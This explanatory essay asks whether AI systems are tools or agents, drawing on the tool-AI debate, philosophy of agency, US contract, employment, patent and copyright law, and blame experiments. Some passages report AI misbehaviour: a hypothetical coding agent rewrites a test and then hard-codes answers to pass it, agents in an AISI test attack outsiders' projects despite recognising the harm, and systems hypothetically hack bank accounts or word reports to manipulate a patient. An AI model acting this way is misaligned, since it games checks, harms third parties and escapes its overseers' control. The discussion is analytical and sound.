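"Tool" has a much narrower meaning here than in most of the definitions discussed earlier. A "tool AI" informs somebody and leaves the action to them. A washing machine doesn't fit this description because it acts on the clothes by itself, but its owner still uses it to get them clean. Similarly, a system that isn't a tool AI can still be a tool in the broadest sense.

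Tallinn doubted that such a system would stay a tool for long. He asked whether it wouldn't be "rather trivial" to add a main loop, a short program that keeps using the system's predictions to pursue a goal. Karnofsky replied that it probably would be. He had earlier written that connecting a car to Google Maps, so that the software did the driving, was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Tallinn also predicted that groups with competing systems would try to reduce the time their systems spent waiting for a human.

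### Would a tool AI stay a tool?

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, denied Karnofsky's claim that most software makes suggestions and waits for approval. A computer reallocates its memory without user input, a car's stability control works by itself, and trading programs buy and sell in microseconds. Yudkowsky argued that people notice the small part of software they interact with and forget the rest. This seems right as a reply to Karnofsky, but it also shows that calling software a tool or an agent matters little, since stability control acts by itself and is still something drivers use.

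Yudkowsky's more serious objection was to the last line of the program, "report", because a useful report may be very hard to produce. If a chess computer recommends moving a pawn and the player asks why, the full answer is a search through billions of possible sequences of moves. If a system recommends a DNA sequence for making a protein that cures cancer, biologists may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted.

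One could require the system to give only answers that people understand, but then it would be choosing its reports partly for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky repeats a commenter's example of what might go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system reports that death is certain and close. The patient commits suicide, so the disease is gone, the cure cost nothing and the forecast was accurate. The system acted on the patient even though it only displayed text.

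How much this matters depends on whether people can check an answer without trusting the system's report. They could check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with school arithmetic. A recommended drug or business plan is harder to check, like Yudkowsky's protein.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong made a different argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose somebody asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be cleverer and faster than anybody on the staff. For many goals, the best plan will then be to turn the AI into an agent and let it do the work. This step need not be explicit in the plan. Consulting the system often and always following its recommendations might have much the same result.

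A commenter objected that somebody who asks Google Maps for the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't get directions to Timbuktu, and that a tool instructed to do one thing and stop will stop. Armstrong replied that a system can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still be one that makes the system an agent. His reply is more convincing than the objection, but his argument supports a weaker claim than his title. It gives a reason to expect this kind of advice from a good planner, but it doesn't require the planner to want anything, and the person who gets the advice can reject it.

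In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen gave reasons to think that people would turn tool AIs into agents. One uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when part of it is sped up. If a person's decisions take up a fraction h of the total time, speeding up the rest can't make the whole process more than 1/h times as fast. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half of the delay, so it can never run more than twice as fast. Similarly, if a programmer spends ten minutes approving the commands of a coding agent that needs ten minutes for its own work, the job would still take ten minutes even if the agent were infinitely fast.

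The human can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly losing because of the human's mistakes, which could be as trivial as a slip of the mouse. Gwern adds that people who use Google Maps really want to reach their destination without driving, rather than get good directions for driving there.

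Gwern's other main argument is that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its actions can choose what to learn from. A spam filter that can have its owner label the emails it classifies with least confidence may need far fewer labels than one that can't choose which emails are labelled. Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools, because an agent can do anything a tool AI does by taking no action except reporting. As Gwern acknowledges, this assumes that the agent can learn when not to act. The proof also compares only how well the two systems do their task, not what else they might do in the process.

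### What became of the prediction?

Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, wrote that he now took the dangers of AI much more seriously. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives progress in reinforcement learning (training by reward) as one reason. He thought this method might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. It also seemed likely to produce systems whose workings people couldn't follow, whereas he had imagined a tool that would show its reasoning. He still saw some potential in the tool approach, but thought it more likely than he had before that it would prove infeasible.

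When chatbots arrived, they seemed for a while to prove his earlier view right. In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, Ben West (2023) asked readers of an online forum which side had been right. JP Addison answered that both had been fairly wrong. AI had become much more general than the tool camp would have predicted, but it was "extremely non-agentic", and Addison would have expected such general ability to require agency. Daniel Kokotajlo thought developers were clearly moving towards agents. He would consider himself very wrong if the best systems in five years were still basically autocomplete and couldn't take long series of actions without human involvement.

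The AI agents Kokotajlo anticipated arrived before 2028. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a working paper updated in July 2026, lists Claude Code, OpenClaw and Cursor Agent among the most commercially mature agents, and businesses already use such systems for software engineering and research. It cites a survey in which 99% of 1,000 developers of AI for businesses were exploring or developing agents, though "exploring" is a very broad term. Connecting a route planner to a car was difficult, but there was a strong temptation to do it. The paper also discusses driverless taxis, which have to make split-second decisions without consulting anyone.

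Gwern's economic argument has therefore held up well, at least for software. Chai and Railton say that robots and other systems that act on the physical world are still largely in research and early deployment. Gwern also expected regulation and fear of disasters to slow agents down in some fields.

These products also support part of what Karnofsky said. He thought programmers could separate working out an answer from acting on it, and they often can, since the same model can run a chatbot or a coding agent. The two differ mostly in the surrounding software, which runs the model's commands and feeds back the results, very nearly as in Tallinn's main loop. A system can evidently be extremely capable in tool mode too, since the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances worked more like a tool AI. It produced a proof and left people to decide what to do with it.

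Karnofsky's picture of the report fits language models less well. His program scores its options in a step that people can inspect, whereas a language model has no list of scores to display. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added two numbers, it described a method that it hadn't used. This needn't be deception, but a person reading such a report can't rely on it to show how the system arrived at its answer.

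### What does it take to be an agent?

Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents concerns how a program works. A philosopher could accept that coding agents take actions but deny that they are agents in any deeper sense. Accounts of agency differ mainly in whether they require an agent to have a mind.

According to Margaryan, an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct while carrying out a plan, and reflects on itself. Margaryan argues that current machines can't do these things, so calling AI a collaborator is as misguided as calling it a rival. Margaryan quotes the American computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined people setting the goals and judging the results while computers did the routine work. But even Licklider admitted that people might stay involved more to help the machines than to get help from them.

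It isn't obvious how to tell whether a machine has Margaryan's four features. A coding agent can draw up a plan, notice that a repair has broken something else and criticise its own earlier work. If these abilities are enough, it has at least a weak form of each feature. If the features require conscious thought, it probably has none of them, but then the list adds little to the requirement of consciousness.

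Even if AI systems are not agents, it doesn't follow that they are tools. A cloud also lacks forethought, but it is not a tool. To conclude that AI systems are tools, Margaryan needs the further claim that people use them for their own purposes. That claim is true, but it would still be true if AI systems were agents.

Other philosophers treat agency as a matter of degree and don't require a mind like ours. Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes a system's agency by how goal-directed and autonomous it is, and by its ability to affect the world, plan ahead and act for reasons. Luciano Floridi argues in *AI as Agency without Intelligence* (2025) that AI is a new form of agency that doesn't require intelligence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grade agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality,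 and combine the grades into an "agentic profile". A chess program that played all day without supervision would score high on autonomy and very low on generality, a difference that a single score for agency would hide.

Chai, a computer scientist, and Railton, a philosopher, give the fullest recent account of this kind. They list seven capacities, which can be illustrated by a coding agent that repairs a checkout page. The agent has to represent its surroundings, such as the files and error messages. It needs a goal and some expectation of which changes would serve that goal. It then has to decide on a change, plan a series of steps and keep track of them, and learn from the result when a test fails unexpectedly. The seventh capacity, autonomy, is the ability to do all this more or less without outside control.

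By this standard, even very simple systems can count as agents. The larva of a sponge, which has only a precursor of a nervous system, can swim towards light, avoid threats and find a place on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn the layout of a room and start itself when the floor gets dusty. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either of them "some title to being an agent", as long as people remember how limited they are. Both differ from a grain of sand carried by a current, even if the grain follows the same path.

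For now, people set most of the goals of AI agents, and the systems choose only the sub-goals and plans. Animals and people can also revise their final goals. Chai and Railton treat this difference as a limit of current systems, not a reason to deny that they are agents. That seems fair, since a gardener who tidies a hedge because an employer wants it done is still an agent.

The table applies three of these accounts to the earlier test cases. Chai and Railton themselves discuss chatbots and coding agents, but most of the other entries are inferences from the definitions.

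| Case | Agent, by Karnofsky's distinction? | Agent, by Chai and Railton's capacities? | Agent, by Margaryan's features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | No | No | No |
| Washing machine | No, since it compares no options | Barely | No |
| Route planner | No | Barely, since it only displays a route | No |
| Chatbot | No, if it only answers | To a limited degree | No |
| Coding agent | Yes | To a considerable degree | No |
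| Guide dog | Yes, if the distinction applies to animals | To a high degree | Unclear |

The undemanding accounts are more useful for comparing systems, because they distinguish a chatbot from a coding agent, while Margaryan's groups both with hammers. But they do little to show that AI isn't a tool, since a robot vacuum cleaner can count as an agent on these accounts and still be a tool.

In *AI is not a Tool* (2025), Alexander van Biezen of UCLL University of Applied Sciences in Belgium argues that AI is an agent instead of a tool. Van Biezen defines AI agency as the ability to make decisions autonomously or semi-autonomously. Organisations are increasingly giving AI decisions that only people used to make, and van Biezen concludes that nobody can go on assuming that AI is a "dumb tool" under complete human control. The article is a philosophical argument about the future of work and offers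 no new data on how organisations use AI.

Van Biezen is right that people hand decisions to AI systems, and right to warn that managers may not notice how many. But the argument is against the word "dumb". It assumes that a tool must be passive and entirely under control. A vulture's stone is a tool even though nobody controls it once it is falling, and a thermostat is a tool that makes a semi-autonomous decision about when to heat the room.

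### Is agency a name for our ignorance?

David Holtgrave, who teaches philosophy at the University of Halle-Wittenberg in Germany, takes the opposite side in *An Agent or a Tool?*. He doesn't deny that some notion of agency could apply to AI, but he asks what anybody gains by using it when a human agent is already involved. When a painter puts bread in a toaster, we could describe both the painter and the toaster as doing something, but "the painter toasted the bread" leaves nothing out.

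He then imagines that the painter buys a robot that paints on command. The robot can draw a single line well, but the more complicated the picture, the more likely it is to come out wrong. With time, the painter learns which commands work and what to expect from them. Two visitors who have watched the robot complain that the painter didn't really make the picture. To the painter, who has mastered the robot, it is just another way of drawing lines. Holtgrave thinks that the visitors would have to agree if they knew what the painter knows, and that they would then attribute any flaw in the picture to the painter's mistake in using the robot.

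The painter has practical knowledge, the kind people get from using something. It doesn't require understanding how the thing works inside, since a photographer can master a camera without knowing much physics. It also doesn't require complete control over the result. Someone who throws dice intends an outcome that depends on chance, and nobody explains the number that comes up by appealing to a second agent. So Holtgrave doesn't see a problem if a chatbot answers the same prompt differently each time.

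He concludes that people see an agent in a device mainly when they don't know how to use it. If someone burns their hair by trying to dry it with a toaster, the toaster's agency is a bad explanation. Likewise, when an AI system does something its user didn't want, we should suspect that the user mishandled it before supposing that it wants something else.

This is often good advice, since many complaints about what a chatbot "decided" to do would disappear if users wrote better prompts. The argument is weaker for a system that pursues its user's goal by means the user didn't intend.

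Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a fault in how a program handles dates, and a test checks the result. The agent instead changes the test to accept the wrong date. This doesn't surprise the programmer, who has used the agent for a year and knows that it does this in about one run in fifty. The programmer locks the test file and starts again. This time the agent writes code that gives the right answer only for the dates in the test.

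Holtgrave could say that the programmer has all the practical knowledge they need and is accepting a known risk, as a gambler does. That would be a good account of who is responsible and how often to expect trouble, but it doesn't explain why locking the file led the agent to try this particular trick. The obvious explanation is that the agent was working towards a passing test and, with one route blocked, found another, which dice and toasters don't do. An experienced user would probably rely on this explanation more than a beginner, because it helps them guess what the agent will try next, so describing the system as pursuing a goal is here part of practical knowledge and not a substitute for it.

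The agent that attacked a stranger's software project in AISI's exercise fits Holtgrave's account somewhat better, because AISI's staff didn't know what it might do. But if they had known more about the agent, its attack would have looked just as much like the pursuit of a goal.

Guide dogs raise a similar problem. A good handler knows the dog very well and relies on it to refuse a command that would take them both into traffic. The refusal goes against the command but fits the handler's wish to cross the road alive. Nobody would say that the handler sees the dog as an agent only because they don't know how to use it.

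Holtgrave's argument is stronger on credit and blame. A programmer who knew that the agent might cheat can't use its cheating to excuse a faulty program. But an editor who prints an article by a reporter known for inventing quotations has no excuse either, and the reporter is certainly an agent, so the programmer's responsibility doesn't show that the AI system is only a tool.

### Can something be both?

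Holtgrave grants that a labourer on a building site can be both an agent and a tool. He thinks the labourer differs from an AI system because, if the building fails, we wouldn't explain the failure by saying that the managers didn't understand how to use labourers. But we sometimes do explain failures that way. If a manager sent an untrained labourer to wire a house and it caught fire, people would blame the manager for misjudging what the labourer could do, without doubting that the labourer was an agent.

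Being an agent and being a tool seem mutually exclusive largely because people switch between asking what kind of thing something is and asking what role it has. On most of these accounts, "agent" describes what a thing can do, while "tool", in the broadest sense, describes how somebody uses it. Aristotle's lookout uses judgement to watch for rocks and report them, and the helmsman uses the lookout to steer the ship. The LessWrong thread *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* raises the possibility that all agents are tools, though not all tools are agents. The claim that all agents are tools goes too far, since a hermit may serve nobody's purposes, but it is closer to the truth than the idea that nothing can be both.

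Some narrower definitions make agents and tools mutually exclusive. Karnofsky distinguished tool AI from agent AI by what happens at the last step, so a system that carries out its best plan isn't a tool AI in his sense, at least while it is doing so. Dron's definition also excludes anything that organises the work by itself. People can adopt either definition if it suits their purpose, but ruling that a system isn't a tool under one of them doesn't show that nobody is using it as a means to an end.

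Chai and Railton want AI agents to work with people as collaborators and "not simply as tools", and they compare these agents to corporations. A corporation can pursue goals, own property and outlive its founders, and they count it as an artificial agent even though it has no single mind. Yet people set up companies as instruments, for instance to sell umbrellas without risking their own houses. An estate agent also serves someone else's purpose, deciding how to advertise a house and which offers to take seriously in order to sell it for the owner.

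## What changes if an AI system is called a tool?

People who argue over the word "tool" often expect it to determine who pays when something goes wrong. American law is a good place to check this, because lawmakers, judges and officials have all had to deal with software that acts on someone's behalf, and many of them have called it a tool.

### Software that makes contracts

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law written by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it. The Act covers "electronic agents", meaning programs or other automated means that someone uses to start or answer a transaction "without review or action by an individual". In one of the drafters' examples, an online bookshop's computer takes and confirms an order by itself.

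In an official comment, the drafters call an electronic agent "a tool of that person" who employs it, and say that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results because a tool has no will of its own. A bookshop that sells through an electronic agent therefore can't get out of a sale because none of its staff knew about it. Two machines can also make a contract with each other without anyone being involved at the time. The law normally looks for an intention behind a contract, and the drafters found it in the way people had programmed and used the machine.

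The drafters called an electronic agent a tool, even though the absence of human review is part of what makes a program an electronic agent. This reverses the guidance definition of a tool, much as Fagan's "autonomous tool" does.

They mostly had in mind programs with preset rules, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts from a supplier's computer. But they foresaw that developments in AI might produce agents able to "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggested that courts could interpret the definition to include them. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* says the Act applies to AI agents that make purchases, though it is less clear who is responsible when those agents make mistakes.

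Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to buy running shoes and it orders forty pairs. Nobody programmed a rule about how many to buy, so any intention behind the order has to come almost entirely from the customer's decision to use the agent. That seems enough if the shop had no reason to suspect a mistake, but less so if the order was obviously absurd. The Act lets individuals cancel some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's machine, provided they report the mistake promptly, give back what they received and haven't benefited from it. A mistake by the customer's own agent may not count.

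### Who turned down Derek Mobley?

Since 2017, Derek Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used recruitment software from Workday, and had been rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. Mobley, who is Black, over forty and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday for discrimination, and Workday replied that it was only a software vendor.

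The relevant laws apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. A legal agent is somebody who acts on another's behalf, so Mobley had to show that Workday, the company, was acting for the employers. A judge dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), Mobley had not said whether the software applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both.

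After Mobley added more detail to his complaint, Judge Rita Lin allowed part of the case to continue in July 2024. Her order in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, depends on what the employers had delegated to the software. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire. An email company that delivers the rejections is not an agent either. Mobley claimed that Workday's software did more than apply employers' criteria "in a rote way", since it rejected some candidates and recommended others. If so, the employers had delegated a traditional part of hiring, and Workday could be liable for how its software carried it out.

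Lin gave the example of a vendor that secretly designs its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers who use it don't know this, so they have not discriminated intentionally. If the vendor is not liable either, nobody seems to be. She also saw no reason in the statutes to treat a delegated decision differently because software made it instead of a person reading CVs.

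Her test resembles the distinction between automating computation and automating problem-solving, because both depend on who supplied the method of selection. But they don't match exactly. If a vendor wrote a fixed list of its own criteria, without using AI, employers who relied on that list to decide would still have delegated the decision.

The order calls Workday's products "tools" from its first paragraph, but the label did not protect the company. Lin had to assume that Mobley's factual claims were true, so she did not find that the software had discriminated. She dismissed his claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, but let him argue that its software had put people like him at a disadvantage. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged forty and over.

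### Inventors and authors

American courts have held that only a human being can be an inventor under patent law, and that the crucial step is "conception", which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention in one's own mind. A general goal or research plan is not enough. In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance that treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or a research database. It replaced guidance from February 2024, which had applied the test for joint inventors to inventions made with AI. The office now uses that test only for inventions with more than one human inventor.

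Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a compound that blocks a certain enzyme, and the system produces one that works. Because the system is an instrument, the chemist doesn't have to share credit with it. But setting a machine going doesn't make someone an inventor, even though it is enough to bind a bookshop to a sale the machine makes. The chemist may not have conceived the compound either, in which case the invention has no inventor and nobody can properly patent it.

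The result was similar in copyright law when the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington agreed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that an author has to be human. The judges noted that the Copyright Act ties authors' rights to things like a lifespan, heirs and a signature, and that it treats machines as tools. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

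Thaler had also argued that he was the author because he built and used the machine. The appeals court would not consider this argument because he had given it up earlier, so the case doesn't settle how much a person has to contribute. In January 2025, the Copyright Office said that, with the systems then available, prompts alone did not give people enough control over the result to make them its authors.

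| Legal source | What decides the matter | Does human guidance count? |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic Transactions Act | Whether somebody used the program to make the transaction | Nobody has to guide the program while it works |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Whether employers delegated part of the hiring decision | Yes, because a program that only applies an employer's criteria does not make its vendor an agent |
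| Patent Office guidance | Whether a person conceived the invention | Yes, and setting a goal is not enough |
| *Thaler v. Perlmutter* | Whether the named author is human | The court did not decide |

Lawyers used the word "tool" in all four cases, but with different effects. Calling a system a tool made users answerable for contracts, left a software company open to a lawsuit, and denied machines credit without guaranteeing any to their users. The effects differed because the laws have different purposes. Someone who orders books needs to know that the shop will honour the sale, whereas a patent is supposed to reward a person for inventing something. The European Union's AI Act defines AI systems without using the word, partly by whether they infer their outputs.

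### Whom do people blame?

Jurors and voters bring their own ideas about responsibility, regardless of the law. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online experiments with participants from Britain and the United States on how people divide responsibility between an AI system and the humans around it. Each participant read a story in which a widely used AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after a conversation with a user. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on several scales, including how much it caused the losses and how much it was to blame.

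The second experiment varied the AI system's autonomy. About 160 people each read one of three versions. In the first, Brown tells the system to make money by breaking into the bank's accounts. In the second, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and it decides by itself to hack the accounts. In the third, he only mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the system sets out to gain money and influence on its own initiative.

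| Who chose the goal and the method? | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose both | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI the method | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Blame shifted from the user to the AI system when the system chose the method. It hardly shifted further when the system also chose the goal, which is surprising, since a system that decides to seek power seems much less like a tool than one that goes too far in carrying out a task. Participants seem to have cared much more about whether Brown gave an explicit instruction than about whether he set a goal.

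But the stories also differ in what Brown asks for. In one he is "a malicious user" who orders the hacking, and in the other he wants money quickly but asks for nothing illegal. People would probably blame him more for ordering a crime whatever he used, so the experiment can't show how much of the change was due to the system's autonomy.

The third experiment gets closer to the idea of a tool by swapping the roles, so that the AI system gives the instructions and the human does the hacking. A human who broke into the bank on explicit orders from an AI system scored about 87 for blame, compared with 47 for an AI system that carried out the same order from a human. Participants evidently thought that obeying orders was a much better excuse for a machine than for a person. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see the machine as less free to refuse.

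In the fourth experiment, the story included the company that developed the system. The company had released it either without running safety tests or after the tests showed that it could attack banks. Participants held the developer highly responsible in both versions. As a result, they held Brown less responsible, especially when he had only asked for money, but their ratings of the AI system changed little.

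The last experiment described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When Brown had set only the goal, participants gave him a blame score of 28, compared with 50 from other participants who had read about a single system. The part that Carro and Lagnado call a tool got the most blame, at 79. A company that wanted to protect its customers from blame might therefore do better to describe its product's parts in detail than to argue about what to call the product.

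Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody will be responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous system does. Their results show that people still blame humans, but the worry is partly about whether anyone *deserves* the blame, which a survey can't establish. The experiments varied what the system did and who else was involved, but didn't test whether calling the same system a "tool" or an "agent" changes people's judgements.

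### Should people keep AI a tool?

Some writers use "tool" to describe the sort of AI that people ought to build. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is "normal technology", like electricity or the internet and not a new species. They say this is a description, a prediction and a recommendation. They think people can and should stay in control of AI, without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs.

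Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is that technology takes a long time to change how people work. Factory owners got little benefit from electric power for decades, until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. In risky fields, caution slows adoption further. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this to keep adoption slow where mistakes can do serious harm, which gives people time to develop controls. They also expect controlling AI to become a growing part of many people's jobs. They think drastic restrictions will do more harm than good if governments prepare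 for a superintelligent rival and AI turns out to be a normal technology.

The argument about slow adoption is persuasive for hospitals. It is less reassuring about AI agents being tested, because Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the risks come mainly from using AI rather than developing it. In July 2026, agents attacked Hugging Face and a stranger's software project during tests, before any hospital or bank had to decide whether to adopt them.

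Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, agrees that AI should remain a tool but doesn't expect this to happen by itself. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) distinguishes three properties: autonomy, generality (the range of tasks a system can handle) and intelligence (how well it does them). Aguirre would forbid developers to combine all three in one system at or above the level of the most capable humans. Such a system could replace people wholesale, and he thinks nobody could reliably control something they could neither understand nor predict.

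Developers could still build a great deal within these limits. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre gives the examples of a bidding program that acts alone but only in auctions, a small language model that can discuss anything but not very well, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go superbly and does nothing else. He calls such systems "Tool AI". Unlike Karnofsky's tool AI, which only reports its answer, Aguirre's can act by itself if it is limited enough in other ways. He accepts that systems with two of the properties at a high level would need careful management. He writes that being a tool doesn't make a system safe, only not inherently unsafe, and illustrates the difference by comparing a chainsaw with a pet tiger.

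Aguirre also wants guarantees for systems that act with some autonomy. Developers would state the probability of a particular failure and give a reason to believe the figure, as engineers do in other dangerous fields. Ideally, they would prove mathematically that a person can always shut the system down. Such proofs are possible today for simple properties of short programs, and he hopes AI will help extend them to much larger ones.

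The weak point of the plan is autonomy, because it is easy to add. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances was general and extremely capable, and software like that used for coding agents could let such a model act by itself for hours. A rule that applied only to models would miss this added autonomy, while extending it to finished systems would mean covering everyone who can write a short loop. This may be why Aguirre doesn't rely on the rule alone. He also proposes legal limits on the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI, and strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, for those who combine all three properties. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from this liability. Classifying a system as a tool would then have real legal consequences, which it mostly doesn't now.

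Anthropic has considered a more obedient kind of AI and decided against it. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, the company discusses training a model to care only about following an outside source, such as its developer or a document. Such a model might refuse to help build a biological weapon because the rules forbade it, without caring about the people the weapon would kill. Anthropic sees some advantages in this approach, because a model with no values of its own would have less reason to resist human oversight and might fit more easily into a limited role.

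But if the model ever stopped following its source, it would have no other ethics to fall back on. Anthropic also worries that training for obedience and indifference could affect the model's character in other unwanted ways, and that people have very little experience of minds so unlike their own. It therefore tries to give Claude good values while asking it, for now, to give higher priority to not undermining human oversight. Claude may refuse to take part in something it judges to be wrong, much as a guide dog may refuse to step into traffic, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape to prevent people from correcting it.

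The AISI exercise is discouraging for this approach. When researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually answered that its attack would harm a real person, yet it continued. Anthropic wrote the constitution for models on general release, and Mythos 5 went only to selected users, but Perez reports that Fable 5, the public version, was the same model with filters added. A purely obedient model would not necessarily have done better. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, so a model that only followed instructions would have had no reason to stop.

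### What the word leaves out

L. M. Sacasas, who writes a newsletter about technology and culture, thinks that discussions of control miss how AI changes the people who use it. In *Your AI Is Not a Tool* (2026), he calls AI an environment because it surrounds people and alters how they see things, whereas they can pick up a tool and put it down. He draws on the social critic Ivan Illich, who came to think that people had passed from an age of tools to an age of systems in the mid-twentieth century. A person using a system is part of it and cannot direct it from outside, as they could a tool.

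For this reason, Sacasas has little faith in advice to use AI carefully. People tried to use smartphones and social media carefully for nearly twenty years, and he thinks the technology changed even the most vigilant of them. He offers what he admits is an anecdote from a reader at a company of 600,000 people, who had noticed that the teams using AI most carefully were losing the ability to tell a good option from a safe one. He also quotes his friend Antón Barba-Kay, who compares calling AI "a valuable tool that requires vigilance" to recommending that people take their cocaine with a pinch of salt.

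Sacasas is right that somebody can close a chatbot and still spend the day reading what their colleagues produced with one. But this is an objection to the word "just" in "just a tool". People who say that AI is just a tool often mean that it has no effect except the one its user chose, and this isn't true even of simple tools. Using a hammer for thirty years changes a carpenter's hands and habits. The broad definition doesn't require a tool to leave its user unchanged.

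*Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (Shneiderman, 2026) describes an exchange between Ben Shneiderman, a pioneer of research on how people use computers, and Chirag Shah, who studies how people search for information. Shneiderman wrote to Shah that any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)", because only people have goals and intentions. Shah agreed that AI is a tool but replied that calling it one might understate the practical stakes. A hammer doesn't change what its users believe they know, weaken their motivation to learn or obscure who deserves credit for the work. Shah thinks AI systems do all of this, even though they have no agency, because companies present them as if they did.

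If Shah is right, design is part of the remedy. Shneiderman proposes adding a control panel to the blank box where people type their requests, with choices of goal, style, tone and format. Users would see what the system can do and would find it harder to imagine that they were talking to a helpful person. He believes the panel would also make it clearer that users are responsible for the results. He sketches the panel but does not test it, and it would suit someone writing a job application better than someone leaving an agent to work overnight.

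### Can people stay responsible if AI systems are not tools?

The Electronic Transactions Act made users responsible on the grounds that a tool has no will of its own. But users could still be responsible for a system that had something like a will, because the law already makes people answer for others who have wills. If a delivery driver carelessly injures a pedestrian while working, the driver's employer will usually have to pay. Judge Lin likewise reasoned that employers can't escape discrimination law by handing their hiring to somebody else.

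Responsibility also stays with people for a more practical reason. The Fashion Law's *Agentic AI Is Reshaping Commerce. Is the Law Ready?* points out that AI agents are not legal persons, so they cannot owe duties or bear liability themselves, and someone else must. The article argues that the existing law of contracts, negligence, defective products and agency can determine who is liable, though the speed and scale of AI systems strain it.

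Blame is harder to assign than liability. Suppose Henry Brown innocently asks an AI system for money, and the system robs a bank in a way that no one could have foreseen, even though its developer tested it thoroughly. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the law can still determine who is liable, as it does for Aguirre's pet tiger. In many places, a tiger's owner is liable for the injuries it causes however carefully they kept it, and this liability doesn't depend on calling the tiger a tool.

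Paying afterwards is only part of being responsible. Somebody also has to be able to stop the system and know that it is their job. Perez surveyed forty laws and other governance documents on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping AI systems in only seven. In June 2026, the US government used an export-control order to bar foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it had to withdraw both models from everybody.

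Giving everyone the power to stop a machine doesn't solve the problem either. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and caught his clothing in the steps. Passengers went by for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a working way to interrupt AI agents at each place where somebody could halt them. Lawmakers could impose that duty without first deciding whether an agent is a tool.
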